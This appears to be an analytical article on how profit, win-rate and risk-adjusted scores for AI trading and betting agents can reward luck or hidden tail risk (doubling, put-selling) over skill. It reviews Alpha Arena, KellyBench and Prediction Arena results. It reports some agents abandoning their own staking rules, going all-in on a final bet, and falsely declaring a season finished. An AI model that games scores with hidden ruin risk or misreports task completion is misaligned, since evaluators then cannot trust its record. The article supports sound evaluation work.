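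Witkowski and colleagues mention a similar lottery for play-money contests, in which each contestant's chance of the prize is proportional to its final balance. If the total amount of money is fixed, contestants then want to maximize their expected balance rather than their chance of finishing first. This removes the incentive to gamble for rank, but contestants now have the same incentives as under a mean-profit score, where an agent with an edge should still stake far more than the Kelly criterion recommends.

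## Doubling after losses and other strategies that hide rare ruin

Most of the gamblers described so far accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of a large win. An agent without an edge can also do the opposite, making small gains most of the time while running a small risk of losing everything. The doubling agent from the earlier examples does this. Its many steady profits are harder to distinguish from skill than a lottery winner's single large win.

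### The doubling calculation

For example, the doubling agent might start with 1,023 units and make fair even-money bets. It begins each round by staking one unit, and the round ends at the first win, which recovers the round's losses and leaves a profit of one unit.

The bankroll covers ten bets, since 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. A round therefore fails only if the agent loses ten bets in a row, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The expected profit of a round is

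(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0.

Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds, or about 200 bets, and sets its winnings aside so that each round starts with the same 1,023 units. It wins every round with probability (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 91%, and finishes 100 units ahead. In the other 9% of runs it loses 974 units on average, which brings the average over all runs to zero. A larger bankroll doesn't change that average. With 2,047 units the agent can afford an eleventh bet, which halves the chance of failure and roughly doubles the loss.

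On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red pays even money but wins only 18 times in 38. Ten losses in a row now have probability (20/38)¹⁰, or about 1 in 613, and the expected profit of a round is

1 − 1,024 × (20/38)¹⁰ ≈ −0.67 units.

Over 100 rounds the agent loses about 62 units on average, but it finishes exactly 100 units ahead about 85% of the time. An agent that survives at roulette ends with the same profit as one that survives the fair game, so the profit doesn't show how bad the bets were.

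### Which scores it inflates

A lottery agent might pay one unit for a 1-in-1,024 chance of gaining 1,023. The doubling agent takes the other side of that bet in every round. The two strategies have the same expected profit, but they do well on different scores. The table compares one bet by the lottery agent and 100 rounds by the doubling agent with 200 bets by the steady agent, which has a real edge.

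| Score | Steady | Doubling | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profitable runs | 74% | 91% | 5% |
| Typical (median) profit | +172% | +10% | −100% |
| Expected profit | +632% | 0% | 0% |

Ranking agents by their share of profitable runs puts the doubling agent first. The median also overstates its ability, though not by enough here to rank it above the steady agent. By the earlier bound on fair bets, an agent without an edge can multiply its money by 1.9 with a probability of up to 1/1.9, or 53%. Its median profit can therefore be 90%, which would beat many agents with a modest edge.

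Win rate depends on what the evaluator counts. The doubling agent wins half of its bets but 99.9% of its rounds. A trading record in which a series of purchases counts as one position would show a win rate close to 99.9%.

Even the mean-profit score is misleading when it is based on only a few runs. In about 61% of five-run evaluations, the doubling agent finishes every run exactly 100 units ahead. A leaderboard that shows a plus-or-minus figure beside the average would then show a spread of zero. If the evaluator discards bankrupt runs or records them as zero, the agent benefits from the kind of floor on losses described earlier.

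The Sharpe ratio of a record that ends before the loss can be enormous. Measured by the round, every profit is the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Measured by the day, it is finite. Suppose the agent makes 20 bets a day and then finishes the round it is in. The day's profit is one unit plus one for each win in the first 19 bets, which averages 10.5 units with a standard deviation of √(19/4), or 2.18. If the risk-free rate is zero,

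daily Sharpe ratio = 10.5/2.18 ≈ 4.8.

The steady agent's ratio over 20 bets is only about 0.39. The doubling agent's true ratio is zero, but this isn't visible in its record until a round fails, and it has about an 81% chance of going 20 days without a failure.

### Selling insurance against crashes

Investors can build the same kind of record without doubling anything. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and applied its trading rule to real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

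| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The rule requires no skill at predicting prices. Capital Decimation Partners regularly sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, called the strike, so the seller in effect insures the buyer against a crash. The fund chose strikes about 7% below the current index and options lasting at most three months. When the index stayed above the strike, the fund kept the price of the option and owed nothing.

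In its first sale, in December 1991, the fund had $10 million of capital and sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360 while the index was at 387. Each contract pays $100 for every point the index finishes below the strike. If the index had been down 20% when the options expired, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million. The fund never faced a fall like that in its eight-year record. It lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, but gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%.

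### Adding to a losing position

A trader who buys more of an asset as its price falls is using something close to a doubling strategy. Suppose an agent buys one share at $100, two more at $90 and four more at $80. Its seven shares cost $600, or $85.71 each, so the price has to rise only $5.71 from $80 for the agent to break even. If it had bought only the first share, the price would have to rise $20. But if the price falls to $70 instead, the agent has lost $110, compared with $30 on the first share alone. The strategy profits from most dips that partly reverse, but takes a much larger loss when the price keeps falling.

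Lo's second invented fund shows that buying as a price falls can be equivalent to selling crash insurance. One of its 500 holdings is a stock that starts at $40. When the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund borrows money to increase its position from 5,850 shares to 33,013. When the price recovers, the fund sells. These trades reproduce the payoff of selling a two-year put option on ten million shares with a strike of $25, although the fund never trades an option. To an investor who reads the weekly list of holdings, this would look like an ordinary strategy of buying at low prices.

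### Imitating a skilled manager

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how long a manager without skill can keep up such a record. Suppose a fund has $100 million in an index and wants to report a return 10% above it:

1. The manager sells options that each pay $1 if the index falls below some level within a short time, and picks the level so that each option costs 9.09 cents.
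2. Selling 110 million of them brings in $10 million. The fund now has $110 million, which is just enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the index stays above the level, the fund keeps the whole $110 million and has beaten the index by 10%. If not, it pays out everything.

(The calculation treats the fund's assets as holding their value until the options expire. Foster and Young also give a version in which the options pay in shares of the index.)

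At a fair price, the fund survives with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. More generally, if a skilled manager multiplies the benchmark return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, the imitator can match the whole record with probability of at least

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

For ten years at 10%, this is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. This is the same 1/a limit that applies to fair bets, but the imitator reaches it while also matching the skilled manager's return every year. The imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money. It needn't be dishonest either, since a manager who wrongly believes in its own ability can take the same risks and produce the same record.

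Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, calculate how long an investor would need to distinguish a skilled manager from an imitator. Suppose the investor initially thinks the two are equally likely, and a skilled manager always beats the market by 8%. An imitator survives each year with probability 1/1.08, so the investor needs about 38 years of unbroken success to be 95% sure the manager is skilled. By the same calculation, an AI evaluator would need about 30 successful runs in a row to distinguish the doubling agent from one that earns 100 units through skill in every run. After five successful runs, the probability of skill has risen only from 50% to 62%.

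### Why fees don't separate them

An investor who can't identify a skilled manager from returns also can't rely on a common fee contract to deter imitators. In Foster and Young's example, the contract pays the manager 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of its excess return. On a $100 million fund, with a safe return of 5% and an excess return of 10%, the skilled manager earns over $80 million in ten years. The imitator expects to earn over $40 million without adding anything to the average return.

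Delaying the bonus makes little difference. Noe and Young describe a trader whose fund beats the market by 5% a year but has a 5% chance each year of being wiped out. The trader's bonus is 20% of the excess return, which comes to 1% of the fund each year. If the bank instead pays it all after five years, the bonus comes to about 5.5% because the gains compound, but the fund has only a 77% chance of lasting that long. The expected bonus over five years is about 4.3% of the fund under either plan.

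Requiring managers to invest their own money doesn't remove the incentive either. The imitator's bets are fair, so their own investment keeps its expected value, and they still collect fees on other investors' money.

A penalty for failure seems more promising. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million, which the investors keep if the fund collapses within ten years. A skilled manager could have invested that $10 million privately and, at 10% a year above the benchmark, gained an extra $15.9 million, so it will want a fee of at least that much. The imitator collects the fee with probability 38.6% and loses the deposit with probability 61.4%. It therefore takes part if

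0.386 × fee > 0.614 × $10 million,

which also works out at a fee of more than $15.9 million. Foster and Young show that this is true in general: any deposit large enough to keep out imitators who care only about expected money keeps out skilled managers as well. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no payment scheme can separate the two using only their past returns.

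Noe and Young say that severe personal penalties do work. The deposit fails because it costs the skilled manager the profit they could have made with the money. A penalty such as a ban from the industry does not hurt a manager who never fails, although real skilled managers sometimes do fail. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts. In their model, taking hidden risks of rare large losses is the best way to fake skill, and even skilled managers may give up good trades to do it. They propose long-term contracts that deter this by making payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance.

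### What an evaluator can do that an investor can't

Unlike these investors, an AI evaluator can count every loss in full, including debts, because an agent can't refuse to take part when the penalties are too high. This gives the doubling agent an expected score of zero and a skilled agent a positive one. Foster and Young distinguish their result, which is about pay, from performance measures, some of which can't be manipulated. But even when losses are counted in full, estimating an agent's expected score takes many runs if ruin is rare.

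Longer runs also help, because after about 709 rounds the doubling agent is more likely than not to have gone broke. It can delay this by making its first stake a smaller share of its bankroll, but that reduces its profit per round by about the same proportion as its risk.

The most useful extra information is probably the list of bets. Someone who sees stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 after successive losses can calculate the chance of ruin before it happens. A list of holdings may not be enough, as Lo's second fund shows, so the evaluator also has to work out how much the account would lose in a crash and how the agent would trade as prices fell. In a simulator, the evaluator can test this by inserting ten losses in a row or a sudden 20% fall in prices.

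### Doubling by AI agents

A limited search found no documented case of an AI agent following a doubling strategy in a trading or betting evaluation. The closest evidence concerns agents that raise their risk after losses or hold on to losing positions.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six small or older models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a model lost an average of ten cents per dollar staked. When the models could choose stakes between $5 and $100, the share of their balance they staked rose by an average of 58% after a loss. With a fixed $10 stake, that share rose by 10%, only because the balance had fallen.

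On this machine, a win gains twice the stake, so a gambler can recover its losses by raising the stake by 50% after each loss instead of doubling it. A gambler who loses $10 of its $100 and then stakes $15 has raised its share of the balance by 67%, which is fairly close to the 58% average. But Lee and colleagues count any fall in the share as zero, and a few very large increases could produce the same average. The models also raised their share by an average of 28% after a win, whereas a gambler following a doubling strategy would return to its first stake. The results show that the models chased losses, but not that they followed a recovery rule.

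The model LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the stake it first chose, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake each round. In most of the fixed-stake games, it stopped at its first loss.

Two studies of simulated markets found milder behaviour. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI agents tended to sell assets that had gained and keep those that had lost, a common human habit called the disposition effect. Keeping a losing position is less risky than adding to it. The agents in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to averaging down, because they placed more buy orders than sell orders when the price was below what they had paid. Order counts alone don't show whether any agent bought more as its losses grew.

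Rare large losses can also dominate an agent's results without any doubling. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,400 closed positions from a fleet of agents run by their own laboratory, mostly with simulated money at live cryptocurrency prices. The exchange or its simulator had liquidated 205 of them, closing them by force because losses had used up the money backing them. These 3.2% of positions accounted for 74% of the amount lost on losing trades.

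Barton and colleagues found that the agents' leverage depended mainly on a risk setting each user chose, and that recent profits and losses had no comparable effect on position size. The typical agent used five times leverage in both calm and volatile markets. The fleet won only 41% of its trades over a four-day sample, whereas a doubling strategy wins almost every trade until it fails.

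## What AI trading and betting leaderboards have rewarded

Most AI agents in public trading and betting contests have lost money. When no agent has a reliable edge, first place tends to go to one that took large risks and got lucky, or to one that hardly bet. The published results include likely examples of both.

### Alpha Arena's first season

In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and allow leverage. Every two or three minutes, each model received the latest prices and its account details, then chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position. Nof1 told the models to maximise profit. It also showed them their Sharpe ratios, hoping to discourage reckless trading.

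The season lasted about 17 days. The table combines the final balances published by ForkLog with habits that Nof1 observed, partly in trial runs before the launch.

| Model | Final balance | Return | Trading habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% | Largest positions, highest stated confidence |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | Wide limits for taking profits and cutting losses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | Rarely bet on falling prices |
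| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | Most trades, much smaller positions than Qwen |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | Usually the fewest trades, wide limits |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | Lowest stated confidence, much smaller positions than Qwen |

The average account lost about 30%, and Qwen, the model that bet most heavily, won. Its win is weak evidence of skill, because a model with no skill would win fairly often just by betting more than its rivals. Suppose six traders have no edge and their results are independent and follow a bell curve, but one trader's results are three times as spread out as the others'. That trader comes first about 35% of the time and last about 35% of the time, while each of the others comes first about 13% of the time.

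The ranking also depended on when the contest ended. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, written during the season, listed DeepSeek in first place with a 46% gain and GPT-5 down 75%. From then to the end of the season, DeepSeek lost more than a quarter of its balance, and GPT-5's remaining balance grew by about 65%.

Claude's account changed just as quickly. In the bitcoin trade that Nof1 published in full, Claude set its leverage to 20, but this setting only determines how much cash has to back a position. Actual leverage is the total value of all positions divided by the account's value. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $107,983 and already held $12,387 of another cryptocurrency, XRP, so its leverage was

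(0.62 × $107,983 + $12,387)/$10,259 ≈ 7.7.

Claude planned to sell the bitcoin if the price rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. It had bought at $108,026, so it stood to gain about $1,844 or lose about $1,032, before fees. This was equivalent to betting 10% of its account at net odds of 1.79.

By the Kelly criterion, that 10% stake was too large if Claude's chance of success was below 42%. If the price was equally likely to move up or down, it would reach the higher limit first about 36% of the time, and the Kelly stake was zero. Claude gave its confidence as 0.72. If that was an accurate probability, the Kelly stake was 56%.

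Bitcoin reached the target price in under 16 hours, when Claude's account was worth about $12,300. Claude finished the season two weeks later with less than half of that. Its prompts included a Sharpe ratio of 0.018 before the trade and 0.026 near the trade's end, but Claude didn't mention the ratio in its published reasoning either time.

Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck, and listed prompt bias, small samples and the short evaluation period among the season's flaws. It had also seen the rankings change from one run to another, while habits such as position size stayed consistent. The season therefore probably revealed more about the models' trading habits than about their skill.

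### Four versions of the same contest

For season 1.5, which began in November 2025, Nof1 switched to US stocks and entered eight models in four parallel contests. Each entry had $10,000, for a total of $320,000. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the four modes, and Lu, in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, adds some details of the rules:

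- New Baseline gave models news, market data and a memory.
- Monk Mode told them to preserve capital and trade less.
- Situational Awareness showed them their rank and their rivals' results, and made first place the goal.
- Max Leverage forced them to use a leverage of 20 on the NASDAQ index and 10 on everything else.

Lu compared the first two modes for seven of the models, using public trading records:

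| Model | Baseline profit | Monk profit | Baseline fees | Monk fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | $907 | $529 |
| Qwen3 Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | $1,299 | $582 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | $1,305 | $1,923 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | $2,086 | $364 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | $2,114 | $1,830 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | $1,876 | $1,067 |

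Lu's student science-fair paper contradicts itself in places. Lu writes that Monk Mode made Grok 4.20 trade less often, but also counts about five times as many trades in that mode. The profit figures are more reliable, at least for Grok, because Aigazine reports the same returns for Grok's two accounts.

All seven models did better in Monk Mode, and the average loss fell from $4,112 to $698. If the mode made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of all seven improving would be 1 in 128. But the models traded the same few stocks over the same weeks, so their results were not independent.

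Lower fees explain only about $570 of the $3,414 average improvement. Smaller positions may explain much of the rest. In Lu's examples, DeepSeek closed a position worth $28,040 in the baseline contest and one worth $3,360 in Monk Mode. Lu reports almost the same average leverage in the two modes, 8.8 and 8.1, but these figures may be the leverage settings, which can differ a lot from actual leverage, as in Claude's bitcoin trade. An agent without an edge loses less when it bets less, so Monk Mode could produce this improvement without making any model better at choosing stocks.

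The awareness mode produced the overall winner. Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 turned $10,000 into $13,459 in that mode, a return of 34.6%, compared with 3.7% in Monk Mode, 1.9% with compulsory leverage and 0.5% in the baseline contest. A second Aigazine report gives the winning balance as $16,171. Seeing its rank may have made Grok trade better, or at least more boldly, but these returns don't prove it.

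But this was the best of 32 accounts. The 14 accounts in the table had an average return of −24%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If all 32 returns came from a bell curve with that average and spread, at least one would reach 34.6% about a quarter of the time. Examining all eight accounts in the awareness mode would better test whether rank encourages gambling. If the models had gambled for first place, those eight returns should be unusually spread out, with more very bad ones as well as a good one.

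Results diverged on the first day with compulsory leverage. According to ForkLog, Gemini 3 Pro reached $11,743 while DeepSeek lost more than $1,000. Gemini also led the overall standings that day, but its baseline account went on to lose 65%, the worst result of the seven.

Each model had only one account in each mode, so a difference between modes could easily be due to chance. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that two runs of the same stock-trading model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Leverage widens such gaps.

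### KellyBench

KellyBench has the advantage of repeated runs. Grady and colleagues ran each of five models five times through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Of the 25 runs, 3 made a profit and 6 ended in ruin. For the sophistication score in the last column, experts used a rubric to grade each agent's methods.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Sophistication |
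|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 12.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two thirds of its money on average and ranks fourth by average return, but it ranks second by best run, 0.4 points behind GPT-5.4. If the evaluator had picked one run of each model at random, which is roughly what a single live season does, Gemini would have come first whenever its best run was picked and GPT-5.4's wasn't. The probability of that is 1/5 × 4/5, or 16%.

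GPT-5.4's best run also depended heavily on one match. The agent started with a simulated bankroll of £220 and staked 8% of its current bankroll on each bet. After a long losing streak, it staked £8.64 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, at odds that returned ten times the stake, and collected £86.40. That stake implies that the bankroll had shrunk to about £108, and the win brought it back to about £186. If the bet had lost and the agent had then made the same bets at the same percentages, it would have finished the season about 28% down instead of 34% up.

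The ranking by average return seems to reflect real differences between the stronger and weaker models. Grady and colleagues compared returns by matchday and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. They found no significant difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, or between Gemini and Kimi. The significant results may be overstated, because all the runs replay the same matches.

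The models that finished lower also tended to forecast less accurately, as measured by log loss (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better). On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the bookmakers' odds, so none had an edge on average. The gap was 0.016 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi.

For a bettor who follows the Kelly rule at fair odds, this gap is also the average fall in the logarithm of wealth per bet. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per run, so full Kelly staking on its own probabilities would have multiplied its bankroll by roughly

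e^(−0.016 × 115) ≈ 0.16,

before the bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 actually kept 92% of its money on average. It avoided most of the damage by staking much less than its forecasts seemed to justify, and in one run it switched to penny bets.

### Stating the Kelly rule and following it

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many then chose their stakes some other way. Grady and colleagues found no principled method of choosing stakes in 9 of the 25 runs when the agent placed its bets. GPT-5.4 discussed the Kelly formula at length and then staked fixed percentages of its bankroll.

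Some agents abandoned their own rules. One Gemini run loosened its criteria until it accepted bets on which it expected to lose up to 10% of the stake on average, and it went bankrupt. One Kimi run overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked its whole bankroll on its final bet. This looks like a last gamble by a contestant who is behind, although Grady and colleagues don't report why the agent did it.

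Even an agent that follows the formula correctly can bet far too much. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's forecasting program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The bookmaker offered net odds of 7, which implies a chance of at most 12.5%. The Kelly stake on the program's estimate was

(7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7 ≈ 32% of the bankroll.

Claude sensibly staked only a quarter of this, £17, and placed two smaller bets on the same match. It lost all three bets, which totalled £28, about 13% of its starting bankroll. If the bookmaker's estimate was right, Claude should not have bet on Burnley at all. Claude then rebuilt the program to give more weight to the bookmaker's odds, and its bankroll recovered from £135 to £219.

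The rubric gives credit for methods even if the bets lose. Grady and colleagues wrote it with people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. It has 45 criteria worth up to 52 points in total. For example, an agent gets no points for ignoring the Kelly rule, one for full Kelly staking and two for staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Another criterion is whether the agent treats newly promoted teams differently.

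A lucky bet can't raise this score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops to last place despite its good run. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points ended in ruin, compared with about 55% of those that scored 5 or less. This relationship is partly built in, because the rubric includes criteria about stakes. A high score doesn't guarantee a profit. The GPT-5.4 run that Grady and colleagues describe as the model's most strategically sophisticated lost 32.9%, the worst result of its five runs.

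Developers could also train a model to satisfy the rubric, so Grady and colleagues keep most of it private. When they gave the rubric to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's score rose to 55% and its average return over three runs improved to −0.7%. The agents hadn't followed all of the instructions. A human with two years' experience modelling football scored 73.1% and made a 5.1% profit, but on only 39 bets. The bettor's own model gave a 38% chance of losing money on those bets.

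Profit scores depend partly on how well agents operate the software, as well as on their forecasting and staking. In 13 of the 25 runs, agents failed to use the betting tools correctly, and in 8 they declared the season over while it was still running. In one run, a Kimi agent did this 39 times. A low balance may therefore mean that the agent couldn't operate the software for long enough to carry out a plan.

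### Prediction Arena

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a single $10,000 account each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. From 9 February, the models also traded real money on Polymarket, another prediction market. They chose from a fixed set of markets on Kalshi but could search for their own on Polymarket.

Zhang and colleagues banned leverage and capped each model's spending at 15% of its account per market because they wanted to see how models perform over time, "not whether they can make one lucky bet". They acknowledge that the cap can hide skill. In their example, a model correctly gives a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents. The Kelly stake is 75% of the account, five times the cap.

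The table splits the Kalshi results at 14 February, as Zhang and colleagues do. The returns for the last 23 days are calculated from the other two Kalshi columns.

| Model | Kalshi, first 34 days | Kalshi, last 23 days | Kalshi, whole period | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | −0.42% |
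| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 0.00% |

In the Kalshi contest, the two worst models of the first 34 days had the smallest losses in the last 23, and the early leader, Grok 4.20, had the second largest. If the ranking measured a lasting skill, the order should have stayed roughly the same. The change makes it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the models' results differed because of systematic gaps in accuracy and risk discipline rather than luck.

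The reversal may have more to do with how much each model bet. Zhang and colleagues mention that only some models kept trading in the second period. In an extreme case on Polymarket, Grok 4.1 Fast beat the other five models by never trading. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket positions and still lost money. That win rate could mean as few as five wins out of seven, and it doesn't account for the prices paid or for positions the model sold early.

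On Kalshi, between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets. One cold spell can decide several of these bets, so they provide less independent evidence. This concentration also weakens the cap, since a model could put 15% of its account into each of six markets that depend on the same weather. On 6 February, Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead. Five days later, it lost 9% of its account in a single session when several related positions went against it.

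Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models for three days with simulated money. In their summary, they highlight Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.02% gain on Polymarket as the best return of any model. They warn in the paper that chance alone could explain a difference of about 5% over three days.

Grok 4.20's results differed greatly across several of these contests. It won season 1.5 of Alpha Arena and came second on Kalshi. In an early version of KellyBench, two of its three runs got stuck in loops and declared the season finished, and the third went bankrupt. The contests used different software and may have used slightly different versions of the model, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a high place in one contest as evidence of general financial skill.

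### When a few runs are enough

Business simulations can give clearer results than betting because their outcomes vary less. In AutoVend, each model's average over three runs is uncertain by only about 6%, so luck in the individual runs is very unlikely to explain GPT-6.1 Sol's threefold lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol's strategy may still have suited that one simulated world especially well.

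Kimi K3's results varied much more, so its uncertainty is about 27% and its rank relative to models with similar balances is much less reliable.

Scoring by rank makes small samples even less informative. If the three models in Andon Labs' four vending games were equally good and the games were independent, there would still be a one-in-three chance that one model would win at least three games.

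### Habit, instructions or the score

The agents that bet heavily may have done so out of habit rather than because the score rewarded it. In Nof1's first season, Qwen took large positions while its rivals, given the same instructions, bet less. The models in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiments also chased losses, even though there was no leaderboard.

KellyBench rewards log wealth, so losing everything is the worst possible result. A quarter of the runs still ended that way, and the scoring is unlikely to have encouraged it. The causes included poor forecasts, unused code and broken commands, so someone who looks only at the bet sizes could mistake incompetence for risk-seeking.

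Instructions and settings also matter. Monk Mode appears to have led the same models to take smaller positions. Barton and colleagues go further and conclude that the "operating layer", the software and settings between the user, the model and the market, determines how trading agents behave. In one of their two fleets, 3,505 accounts all ran the same Qwen model with users' real money for 21 days. Differences between those accounts can't come from the choice of model, but without a second model to compare, there is no way to tell from this fleet how much that choice matters.

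None of these results shows whether agents gamble more when they learn their rank. Nof1 came close to testing this in its awareness mode, but it both showed models the standings and told them to finish first. A clearer experiment would separate the two, as Kirchler and colleagues did with human investors, by adding a group of agents that sees the ranking but still aims for profit.

Such an experiment should measure stakes rather than profits, because the agent chooses each stake before luck affects the result. If stock-trading returns vary between identical runs as much as Wang found, an evaluator would need more than 40 runs per group just for a two-point difference in average return to be twice its standard error. The experimenter could give every agent the same bankroll, odds and probability of winning, change only the ranking information, and compare each agent's next bet with the Kelly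 stake.

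## Risk-adjusted and downside-sensitive scores compared

An evaluator can keep money as the score but adjust it for risk. Investors have used risk-adjusted scores for decades, but these scores are based on different definitions of risk, so they can rank the same agents differently. The four agents from the opening section illustrate these differences. The steady and leveraged agents each make 200 bets, and the lottery agent makes its single bet. The doubling agent starts with 1,023 units and plays 100 rounds, or about 200 bets. Cash earns no interest.

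### The Sharpe and Sortino ratios

The Sharpe ratio is

(average return − risk-free rate) / (standard deviation of returns).

The steady agent gains or loses 10% on each bet. Its average return per bet is 1% and the standard deviation is 9.95%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.1005. The leveraged agent has an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 49.75%, so its ratio is also 0.1005. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) points out that leverage doesn't change the ratio. A Sharpe ranking therefore ties the two agents, even though the steady agent nearly triples its money in a typical run and the leveraged agent loses almost everything.

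The tie makes sense if the evaluator only wants to know which agent finds the best bets. For small, independent bets, the highest possible log growth is about half the square of the Sharpe ratio. Here that is 0.1005²/2, or 0.005 per bet, and the steady agent achieves it by staking the Kelly amount. The ratio does not measure how well an agent chooses its stakes.

The Sharpe ratio can also understate skill at finding good bets, because the standard deviation counts unusually large gains as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the next year, buys those companies and bets against the rest. On American data from 1981 to 1999, this impossible strategy typically gained between 20% and 140% a year in a single industry and never lost money. Yet its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 with the money spread equally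 across industries, and about 2.5 for utilities alone, because the gains varied widely from year to year.

The Sortino ratio deals with this by replacing the standard deviation with the downside deviation. The evaluator squares each return's shortfall below a target, counting returns above the target as zero, then takes the square root of the average. With a target of zero, the steady agent's downside deviation is √(0.45 × 0.1²), or 6.7%, and its Sortino ratio is 0.01/0.067, or 0.15. The analyst who never loses has an infinite Sortino ratio. But leverage cancels out here too, so the leveraged agent also scores 0.15.

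The Sortino ratio gives long shots relatively high scores because its measure of risk ignores large gains. Moving from the steady agent's even-money bet to a bet at net odds of 20 with the same 10% edge lowers the Sharpe ratio from 0.10 to 0.02 and cuts the highest possible log growth by a factor of about 20. The Sortino ratio falls only from 0.15 to 0.10. An evaluator who uses it would greatly overrate an agent that finds its edge in long shots, where only small stakes are safe.

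### Raising the Sharpe ratio without information

Goetzmann and colleagues derive the pattern of profits and losses with the highest possible Sharpe ratio in a given market. Applied to two of the steady agent's bets in a row, their formula gives a simple plan. The agent stakes $100 on the first bet, then $90 if it won or $110 if it lost. The steady agent, starting with $1,000, does the reverse:

| | First stake | Stake after a win | Stake after a loss | Two wins | One of each | Two losses | Sharpe ratio |
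|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Sharpe ratio | $100 | $90 | $110 | +$190 | +$10 | −$210 | 0.1425 |
| Steady agent | $100 | $110 | $90 | +$210 | −$10 | −$190 | 0.1411 |

The plan has a smaller maximum gain and a larger maximum loss, but it makes a small profit in the most common case. Its advantage is tiny over two bets but grows quickly with more. Suppose the evaluator calculates the ratio from the final profits of many complete runs of 200 bets each. The steady agent then scores 0.36, an agent that always stakes the same small sum scores 1.42, and the best possible plan scores 2.54, although all three have the same information about the same bets. The steady agent scores lowest because compounding makes a few of its runs extremely profitable.

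In financial markets, a manager can produce the same pattern with options. Goetzmann and colleagues find that the best fixed strategy is to sell put options, as Lo's invented fund did, along with call options. A call option gives the buyer any rise above a certain price. The manager collects a steady income and gives up the largest gains, but suffers a very large loss in a crash. If the manager can adjust the position over time, the best plan is to borrow more after poor results.

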